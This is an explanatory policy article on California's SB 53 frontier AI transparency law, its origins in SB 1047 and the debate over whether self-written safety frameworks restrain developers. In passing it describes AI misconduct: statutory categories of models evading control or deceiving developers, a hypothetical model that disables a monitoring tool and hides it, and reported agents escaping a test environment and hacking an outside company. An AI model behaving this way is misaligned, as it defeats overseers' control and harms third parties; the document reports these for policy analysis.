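# Frontier AI transparency laws: whether published safety frameworks can constrain development without a ban

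## What the transparency laws require and whom they cover

A frontier AI transparency law requires developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose truthfully how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. It sets no minimum level of safety for models, and developers need no permission to train or release them. California enacted the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53, or SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's client note *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws.

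The California law requires each of the largest developers to write and publish its own safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework." The framework explains how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it applies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published similar documents before any law required them to. Since January 2026, a large developer that departs from its own framework breaks the law.

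People disagree about how much this changes. Some supporters think the law holds companies to their promises while leaving them free to build. Sceptics answer that a company that writes its own rules and may rewrite them is regulating itself. Several trade associations think the duties are already too heavy.

### What the state decides and what it leaves to the company

Suppose an AI model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. A state worried about such a model has several policy tools, which differ mainly in who decides how safe the model must be.

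Under a ban, nobody may build or release the model. Under a licence, a company may do so once a regulator has reviewed the evidence and agreed. A safety standard requires no prior approval, but the law sets a level of care, and a court can later find that the company fell short of it. Liability and disclosure rules both let the company choose its own precautions. Liability makes it pay for the harm if those precautions fail, while disclosure requires it to tell the public what they are.

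SB 53 is a disclosure law that also requires companies to comply with the frameworks they publish, so the state enforces rules that the companies wrote. A company that ignored its own framework and accurately reported doing so would satisfy a pure disclosure law but violate SB 53.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried to set a safety standard. Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The full text is in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) on AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety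 protocol, and have the means to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, under regulations that a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, had to approve.

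The bill went far beyond disclosure. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a company could have kept every promise in its protocol and still have lost because the protocol was poor.

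Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments by industry "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

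The governor then commissioned a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group released a draft in March 2025 and took public comments, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). The final report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) followed on 17 June. Its guiding idea was "trust but verify", and it favoured disclosure by developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation.

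Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took up much of this, and the legislature then cut it back. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes a considerably stronger bill than the one that passed. From 2030, developers would have needed an independent auditor to check every year whether they had followed their own protocols. They would also have had to publish their assessments of the risk from using their models internally, and to give their reasoning for releasing any model whose release posed a catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could have used regulations to update the definition of who was covered, and whistleblower protection would have applied to contractors as well as employees.

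None of these provisions survived. The same committee's analysis for 11 September, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists most of the cuts and explains that they were made to address opponents' concerns. The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

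A few changes made the bill stricter. The July version, as the committee summarised it, required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. The enacted text also requires the developer to "comply with" the protocol and forbids false statements about that compliance. It lowers the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 people to more than 50.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate passed the amended bill by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the 2024 bill. The law keeps a threshold based on computing power, which he had criticised in 2024. It also includes a revenue test, although the working group had cautioned against customary thresholds based on developer size. It drops the earlier bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, shutdown requirement, audits and board.

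### Which models, which companies and which risks

The reach of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depends mostly on its definitions. It defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of computer arithmetic. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

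A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much computing power. Developers are therefore covered from the start of training, even before they release a model. A **large frontier developer** is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory inside a large group counts as large. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up that first passes $500 million during 2027 takes on the heavier duties in January 2028.

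From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update these definitions. Only the legislature can change them.

**Catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

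- by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The enacted cyberattack clause is narrower than the July version, which covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". It now applies only when no human meaningfully supervises the model's conduct, so it appears to exclude an attack that a criminal directs throughout. The statute also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property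 damage.

### The duties

The statute divides its duties between the two classes of developer as follows.

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, implement, comply with, publish, review yearly |
| Transparency report at release | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments |
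| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | To the state, in confidence |
| Truthfulness | About catastrophic risk and its management | The same, and about compliance with the framework |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

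The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters. Four concern the model: how the company sets and tests capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk), what mitigations it applies in response, how it reviews those tests and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risks of in-house use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Four concern the organisation: its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), its response to incidents, and the internal governance that ensures staff carry out the framework. The other two are the company's adoption of national, international and industry standards, and its criteria for updating the framework, along with how it determines that a model has changed enough to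 require new disclosure.

For each of these topics, developers must describe their approach. According to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Under the bill's literal wording, a framework with a very high threshold and loosely worded safeguards covers the required topics as well as a strict one.

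The company must review the framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time, but it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute does not specify which version binds the company between adoption and publication. A company that loosened a commitment and released a model a week later, before publishing the change, could argue that it had complied with the framework then in force. The Attorney General could respond that only the version published on the company's website is binding.

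A developer must publish a **transparency report** before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The July bill would also have required the company to disclose when and how extensively outside testers had access to the model and what limits it placed on them. A system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model, satisfies the duty if it contains the required information.

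Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the grounds for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to the unredacted protocol on request, but SB 53 contains no such right.

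The ban on materially false or misleading statements exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an honest but careless claim is not protected. The text has no equivalent defence for a developer that fails to follow its framework through an honest mistake, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

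Two kinds of information go to the state and stay out of public view. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), California's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company itself proposes. And every frontier developer must report a **critical safety incident** to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The term covers four events:

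- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

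Members of the public may also report incidents. OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's. All of these filings are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual summary with names removed and figures aggregated.

The whistleblower provisions protect a "covered employee", defined as one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted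 the same way without the report. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and brief officers and directors quarterly. California's general whistleblower statute still protects other employees.

The penalty clause in AGORA's full text of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies only to large frontier developers. It covers missing or deficient documents, forbidden statements, unreported incidents, and failures to comply with the framework. Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates the Act but faces no civil penalty under it, although the Act preserves remedies under other laws. The Act overrides new city and county rules on the subject and does not apply where federal law preempts it. OES may accept compliance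 with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own rule.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company with revenues of $3 billion last year begins training a model in March and plans to use 5 × 10^26 operations. It does not have to notify any agency or wait for approval. It must have a framework on its website that applies to the model, and it must follow any commitments in that framework about the training stage, though there may be none.

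Suppose that in June, tests on a company's half-trained model show that it can give expert-level help with a pathogen. The statute itself doesn't require the company to stop training. If the company's framework commits it to pause at this capability threshold until better security is in place, it must pause or risk a penalty. If the framework promises safeguards only before release, the company can lawfully continue training.

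In July the company's engineers start to write software with the model. The company owes no transparency report, because internal use is not deployment, but it must send OES a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from this use. In August the engineers discover that the model has switched off a monitoring tool and concealed the fact. The company must decide whether this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If it does, the 15 days for reporting it have already begun. Later that month an intruder copies the model's weights. This is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Otherwise the company does not have to report it to OES, though the July version of the bill would have required a report to the Attorney General.

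In September the company lets outside specialists test the model, which does not count as deployment either. It releases the model in October and publishes the transparency report on the same day. The report must summarise the pathogen assessment and its result, though the company may withhold details whose publication would endanger the public. The law does not require a waiting period in which an official could read the report before the release. The company may release the model even though its own tests found a serious danger, as long as its framework permits this and its report is truthful. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to judge whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, and a court could have disagreed.

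In December the company improves the model with further training. It needs a new report only if the model has been "substantially modified", and its framework describes how it decides that. In January the company decides that its threshold for pathogens was too cautious and raises it. The company then has 30 days to publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change.

### New York and Illinois

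Both houses of New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) when California was finishing SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law. Both states require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, but neither prohibits them from building or releasing a model.

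## The case that disclosure constrains developers and leaves them free to build

Supporters of these laws see the absence of a ban as a strength. They think lawmakers do not yet know enough to set a safety standard for frontier models, but that legally binding public promises can discipline companies in the meantime. They also expect companies that need nobody's permission to keep building. Newsom wrote on signing SB 53 that California could protect its communities while the AI industry "continues to thrive", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Senator Wiener promised a demonstration "that safety does not stifle success" in his statement in the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

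Labour groups and AI safety organisations backed the bill, and Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so. Wiener told KQED that he had written the bill to match the findings of the governor's working group, so that group's final report contains the fullest version of the supporters' argument.

### The evidence dilemma

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international survey of AI safety by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If a legislature acts before it has good evidence, it may require precautions that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits, the evidence may arrive together with the harm, especially if models' abilities jump suddenly.

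The early internet shows the danger of waiting. Researchers warned for years that its design was insecure. In 1988 a graduate student released a program, later called the Morris worm, that compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the network became commercial they were too deeply built in to remove.

Acting early also has a drawback, because methods of testing AI models go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which proposed a disclosure law two months before the company endorsed SB 53, says they become outdated within months. The working group saw similarly fast change while revising its draft. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people with basic technical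 training make weapons. By May the company had added such safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A law that fixed the tests and safeguards in February might have been out of date before the summer.

The working group learned about this change from Anthropic's own publications, and supporters want the law to guarantee that this kind of information is published. A disclosure law doesn't set a required level of safety, so it can't set the wrong one, and it gives later lawmakers evidence for writing a better rule. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies design the precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, because they have most of the technical expertise, while government bodies check the claims. *California Just Passed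 the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had already called the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

One reason not to leave publication to the companies is that they published unevenly. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for information about how they reduce them. The other reason is the precedent of the tobacco industry. Manufacturers confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Much of what they knew came out through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement worth an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that they do not attribute the same motives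 to AI companies, but they argue that a company with private knowledge of a risk and a product to sell has a reason to keep that knowledge private.

This answers the worry about premature rules better than the worry about late ones. Evidence protects people only once somebody acts on it, and legislatures can be slow. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States didn't require belts in new cars until 1968. The working group itself says society has a fraction of that time with AI. By November 2026, according to Ziosi et al. (Carnegie), models had already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. So if disclosure is to protect the public while the evidence accumulates, it has to change what companies do now.

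### From a published promise to a kept one

The supporters' writings imply a chain of five steps from disclosure to conduct:

1. A company writes down what it will do if a model proves dangerous.
2. People outside the company read the commitment.
3. If the company departs from it, somebody notices.
4. Regulators, courts, investors, customers or staff make the company pay for the departure.
5. The company expects this and keeps its word.

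A company might promise in its framework not to release a model with expert-level knowledge of pathogens until outside specialists have tried and failed to get around its safeguards.

This promise is specific enough to check, because anyone can ask who the specialists were, when they tested the model and whether they failed. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" would be too vague for that. Since the law leaves the wording to the company, disclosure constrains developers only if they choose to write specific commitments.

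Developers must also put their safety commitments in the document that the law covers. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. It said the voluntary policy would describe best practice even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what regulators require. The duty to comply therefore appears to cover only the compliance framework. If Anthropic broke a promise made only in the voluntary policy, it would not violate SB 53 unless it also misled the public about it.

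Bommasani and colleagues generally prefer publication to confidential filing, because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harms from technology, and governments have limited staff. Publication works only if redactions leave the company's promise intelligible and some readers have the time and skill to assess it. A biosecurity researcher could judge whether the company's test was serious, but most of its customers could not.

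Outsiders can look for departures from the framework by comparing it with the transparency report that the company publishes at release. If the report mentions no outside specialists, they can see the gap. But if the company gave the specialists one afternoon and described their work as thorough, probably only the specialists and the company's staff would know.

The law's effect on whistleblowers therefore matters a great deal to the argument. Many whistleblower statutes protect employees who report violations of law. As the working group pointed out, a company that released a model in defiance of its own safety policy might have broken no law, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection. Anthropic's July proposal closed this gap by making it unlawful for a company to lie about its compliance. SB 53 also makes it unlawful for a company to depart from its policy, so a covered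 employee who reports a departure is reporting a violation. But someone who knows about the departure must still be willing to report it, or an outside body must be able to check for it.

**Making the company pay.** Breaking a promise can be profitable, since the company may release its model sooner. Let *G* be that gain, *p* the chance that somebody discovers the breach and acts on it, and *C* the total cost to the company when they do. A company that considers only its own interest keeps the promise when

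*p* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose skipping the outside test is worth $40 million to a developer and the chance of being caught is 50%. Getting caught must then cost the developer more than $80 million to deter it. The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so unless the Attorney General can prove a great many violations, nearly all the deterrence that supporters count on must come from customers leaving, investors losing confidence, engineers resigning, or lawsuits under other laws.

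A company that fears exposure may still find it easier to loosen its framework and publish the change than to comply. Supporters reply that it must do so openly and give its reasons. Anthropic claims that under SB 53 companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly" as models grow more capable or competition intensifies. The word "quietly" matters because the law prohibits only a silent retreat. A company that retreats publicly risks embarrassment, and how much that deters it again depends on who is watching.

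Supporters also point to competition between companies. If two developers each spend a month testing a model before release and publish the results, either could gain a month on its rival by dropping the tests. If it stopped publishing too, outsiders might never find out. Anthropic (2025), in its endorsement of SB 53, warned that developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in this way. A law that binds all the large developers removes the advantage of not publishing. Bommasani and colleagues also expect that if companies publish their safety practices and outsiders verify them, a laggard will stand out and attract scrutiny, and the industry will enter a "race to the top".

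But the law equalises only disclosure, so one of the two developers could still publish a plan for a single week of testing and follow it. This would hurt it only if customers, staff or investors preferred the developer that tested for a month. Anthropic also has an interest in the bill, since it says the requirements would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. Its endorsement is good evidence that a leading developer can tolerate the duties, but rather weak evidence that they restrain anyone.

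### Frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

A published framework may also count against a company after an accident, even if the company followed it fully. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. To decide what care was reasonable, courts commonly consider what others in the same industry do. They have had little evidence of this for frontier AI, and published frameworks are beginning to provide it.

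Suppose criminals use one company's model to make a pathogen. The company never mentioned outside testing in its safety framework, but two competitors had promised such tests and reported carrying them out. The victims could argue that the precaution was known, affordable and becoming customary. If the company had named pathogens as a danger in its framework, it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. If it had done everything its competitors did, and an outside body had confirmed this, the same frameworks and reports would help its defence.

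The working group expects that companies with robust, independently verified practices could reduce their exposure to lawsuits, while those with suspect practices would be the most vulnerable. The group also doubts that having no statute would mean having no oversight. When no law addresses a new technology, courts apply general law case by case, as one did with the Morris worm, and they do so with less information.

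SB 53, unlike SB 1047, sets no standard of care. Brookings therefore reads too much into the law when it argues that the standard of catastrophic risk turns abstract debates into "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". Such a duty has to come from the general law of negligence, and a framework is only evidence of what the duty requires.

That evidence might also lead companies to promise less. An ambitious framework gives a claimant more to quote, so a cautious lawyer may recommend a modest one, and if every developer takes this advice, the industry's custom will be modest too. American courts can find that a whole industry has been careless, but a claimant would then have to prove it without much help from the published frameworks. Lawsuits also come after an injury, and tobacco litigation brought out the truth only after decades of avoidable illness. Damages deter a company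 only up to the amount it can pay, which the worst catastrophes would exceed.

### Why supporters expect innovation to survive

Supporters value a developer's freedom to release a model without approval and its freedom to replace its tests and safeguards when better ones appear. Anthropic contrasted the second freedom with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill, SB 1047.

Some free-market advocates agree. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure and incident reports over technical requirements and approval before release. The foundation thinks this leaves room for experiment and lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandated transparency "the right starting point"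 for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The Reason Foundation, at least, is partly comparing SB 53 with a bill it considered heavy-handed, though.

Small companies are exempt from most of the duties, and the final law's exemption is wider than the one Anthropic had suggested. In its July proposal, Anthropic gave two examples of a possible threshold: about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. A developer with $200 million in annual revenue and $1.5 billion in such spending would exceed both, but SB 53's revenue test would exempt it from publishing a safety framework.

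Supporters also expect the duties to place little burden on developers. Anthropic, responding to the working group's draft, said that thoughtful transparency could be a "low-cost, high-impact" way to build up evidence. Bommasani and colleagues reason that companies already produce much of the information for their own use and would only have to share it. They also believe that the AI industry has not yet reached the "Pareto frontier", the point at which nobody can improve one thing without making another worse. Disclosure practices are so immature, they argue, that companies could become more transparent with little or no harm to innovation, security or trade secrets. They present this as a strong belief and do not measure the harm.

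They cite seat belts, pesticides and building codes to show that technology can thrive under regulation. California, for example, limits the height of a household stair to 7.5 inches, and builders still put up houses every day. But these examples don't quite fit a disclosure law, because they involve mandatory standards, and a regulator evaluates the safety of pesticides. If the examples show that rules need not stifle an industry, they support a stricter law than SB 53 at least as well as they support SB 53.

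### What supporters concede

The working group's report says that "transparency alone is insufficient", since tobacco companies distorted public understanding even when the evidence was available, and it calls for independent verification. It adds that even honest developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand the risks of their own models. Outside evaluators are more numerous, have more varied expertise and are free from commercial ties. The report also acknowledges the criticism that disclosure can become a substitute for real change, which some scholars call "transparency washing". To prevent this, it recommends clear standards for what companies publish and a concrete plan for using that information.

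This matters for judging SB 53 because the legislature removed the annual independent audits from the bill. The law as passed keeps much of what the working group meant by "trust" but less of what it meant by "verify". The Carnegie report calls the law a "critical first step" and says that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Singer was a lead writer of both reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, also helped write the Carnegie report before he moved to Anthropic. Because of this overlap, the Carnegie report's praise for the law's design adds little to the working group's, but its admissions of what is missing are more telling.

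Anthropic wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards than SB 53 requires, and regulators to have the power to update the rules. It also accepted that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models. The Reason Foundation points out that algorithms have often doubled in efficiency about every 16 months, so a developer that needs 10^26 operations for a given level of ability today might need half as many in 16 months and a quarter in 32. An equally capable model would then fall outside the law unless the legislature had changed the definition.

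The foundation also worries that companies might come to treat the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use as paperwork, and that officials might file them without learning anything. It warns that California's experiment could then show the limits of transparency laws and push legislators toward stricter measures.

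## The case that published frameworks remain voluntary in substance

Critics of SB 53 begin from the working group's admission that transparency alone is not enough. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made their case most clearly in a November 2025 brief, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The brief calls the law a good first step and quotes Newsom's remark that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". It objects to the idea that Congress could copy the law for the whole country. Wiener endorsed that idea at a Washington conference in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). One reason to treat state and federal law differently is that California's legislature can amend an outdated law fairly easily, while Congress may take years.

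Supporters stress that companies must now keep their promises. Wiener described the bill as making voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Critics accept this but point out that each company first decides what to promise, and so sets its own limits.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* similarly concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It bases this on scoring the Act against ten principles on a four-level scale. Transparency, security and cooperation each got a 2, five principles including safety got a 1, and data stewardship and explainability got a 0. The scores deserve little weight. SB 53 doesn't try to regulate either of the matters that got a 0, and an earlier scoring under the same scheme, Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles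 Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), was the unedited output of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1.

The phrase about intentions is only partly right, because a large developer's transparency report must also summarise the results of its risk assessments, which are facts about the model. But this duty covers only assessments the developer conducted under its own framework, so a developer whose framework calls for few tests will have few results to summarise.

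### How the bill lost its stronger duties

Jason Winshell attributed much of the law's weakness to lobbying in a September 2025 article for the San Francisco Public Press. The bill was at its strongest in July, when it went to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, which decides in secret which bills reach a floor vote. It came out on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, and by 5 September it had dozens more deletions and additions.

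One of the September changes spares companies from reporting stolen model weights unless somebody is hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told Winshell that a thief with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to civilisation, said the theft itself is the warning sign, because it later causes the injuries.

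The evidence that lobbying caused the cuts is suggestive but incomplete. Wiener's office said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When Winshell asked who had made individual edits, the office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions". The Assembly committee said the amendments addressed opponents' concerns, which fits Winshell's account but doesn't show which opponent obtained which cut.

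Wiener said in February 2026 that independent audits could return under California's next governor. The state has since passed laws on who may audit AI systems, but they don't require developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

New York also weakened its bill, the RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation had called the act a better model because the version the legislature passed required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with that of California's law. Legislators accepted California's text as the base and negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*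 (2025).

### No required level of safety

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a large AI company could satisfy SB 53 by saying, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". That example probably goes too far, but the general point is correct because the statute sets no level that a company's safeguards must reach.

The Act's full text on AGORA defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page saying that the company does nothing contains no such protocols, so the Attorney General could argue that the company had failed to publish a compliant document, which carries a penalty under the Act. The legislature also instructed courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes.

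This is the supporters' best reply on the text. Together with the ten required topics, it prevents a company from saying nothing and probably from publishing an empty framework, but it doesn't rule out a weak plan. The framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, and a company can describe a lax approach accurately. The legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but findings explain why a legislature acted and don't oblige companies to do anything.

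The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make, but the Act doesn't empower any agency to make it by writing rules about what a framework must contain. Unless the legislature amends the Act, the Attorney General would have to sue over a particular framework and persuade a court that it wasn't detailed enough.

### Freedom to revise

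The brief also says that a company can discard a commitment "even at the expense of public safety" by publishing an updated policy. The Act supports this claim, because it requires the company to justify the change but doesn't define an adequate justification or require official approval. A company could apparently justify dropping a commitment by saying that its competitors don't do what it had committed to.

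A company's freedom to revise its framework has some limits. A revision can't cure an earlier breach, so a company that releases a model in May in violation of its framework has still broken the law if it rewrites the framework in June. The reasons it publishes for a revision must also be honest. If the company drops a test to save money but writes that new research has shown the test to be useless, it has made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover how the company updates it, so a company could promise 60 days' notice before loosening anything and would then have to give it.

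These rules catch companies that are careless or dishonest, but a company that plans ahead and is frank about its motives can drop any commitment. Supporters reply that it is harder for a company to abandon a commitment openly than silently. This weakens the criticism but doesn't fully answer it, because the company needs nobody's agreement and may ignore any objections.

### No duty to reduce a known danger

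The most serious charge in the brief is that a company may find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model the public already uses and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. This is true unless the company's own framework creates such a duty. The company also may not have to disclose what it found, which would make the gap wider than the one described in the brief.

Suppose a company releases a model in March that it believes is harmless. In June it discovers that users can get the model to give expert help with a nerve agent. No harm has occurred, so there is no critical safety incident to report. The company published its transparency report in March and must publish another only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If its framework does not cover dangers that emerge after release, the company may leave the model online without telling anyone.

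The Act does place two constraints on a company that learns its model is unsafe. The company can't keep telling people that the model is safe. And the whistleblower rules protect an employee who works on such risks and reports the discovery to the Attorney General, even when the company has broken no law.

Supporters can also point to law outside SB 53. The Act preserves all of companies' other legal duties, and a company that knowingly left a dangerous model online could face a negligence claim. It couldn't argue in its defense that the AI had acted autonomously, because another California law, AB 316, has barred that argument since January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. California companies that ignore known dangers therefore take a legal risk, but this doesn't show that SB 53 adds to that risk, and negligence claims normally come after somebody has been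 harmed.

In a related criticism, Winshell divides the maximum penalty of $1 million by the 50 victims of a mass-casualty event and gets $20,000 per life. But SB 53 penalises only breaches of its own duties, so a company that followed a weak framework and reported honestly and on time would owe no penalty under the Act, even if its model then contributed to 50 deaths.

### Emergencies

Americans for Responsible Innovation says that SB 53 lacks "any emergency response mechanism", and the law's text supports this. OES can receive and review incident reports and pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but it can't order a company to withdraw a model or halt a training run. The Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

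Some emergencies may never reach OES. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

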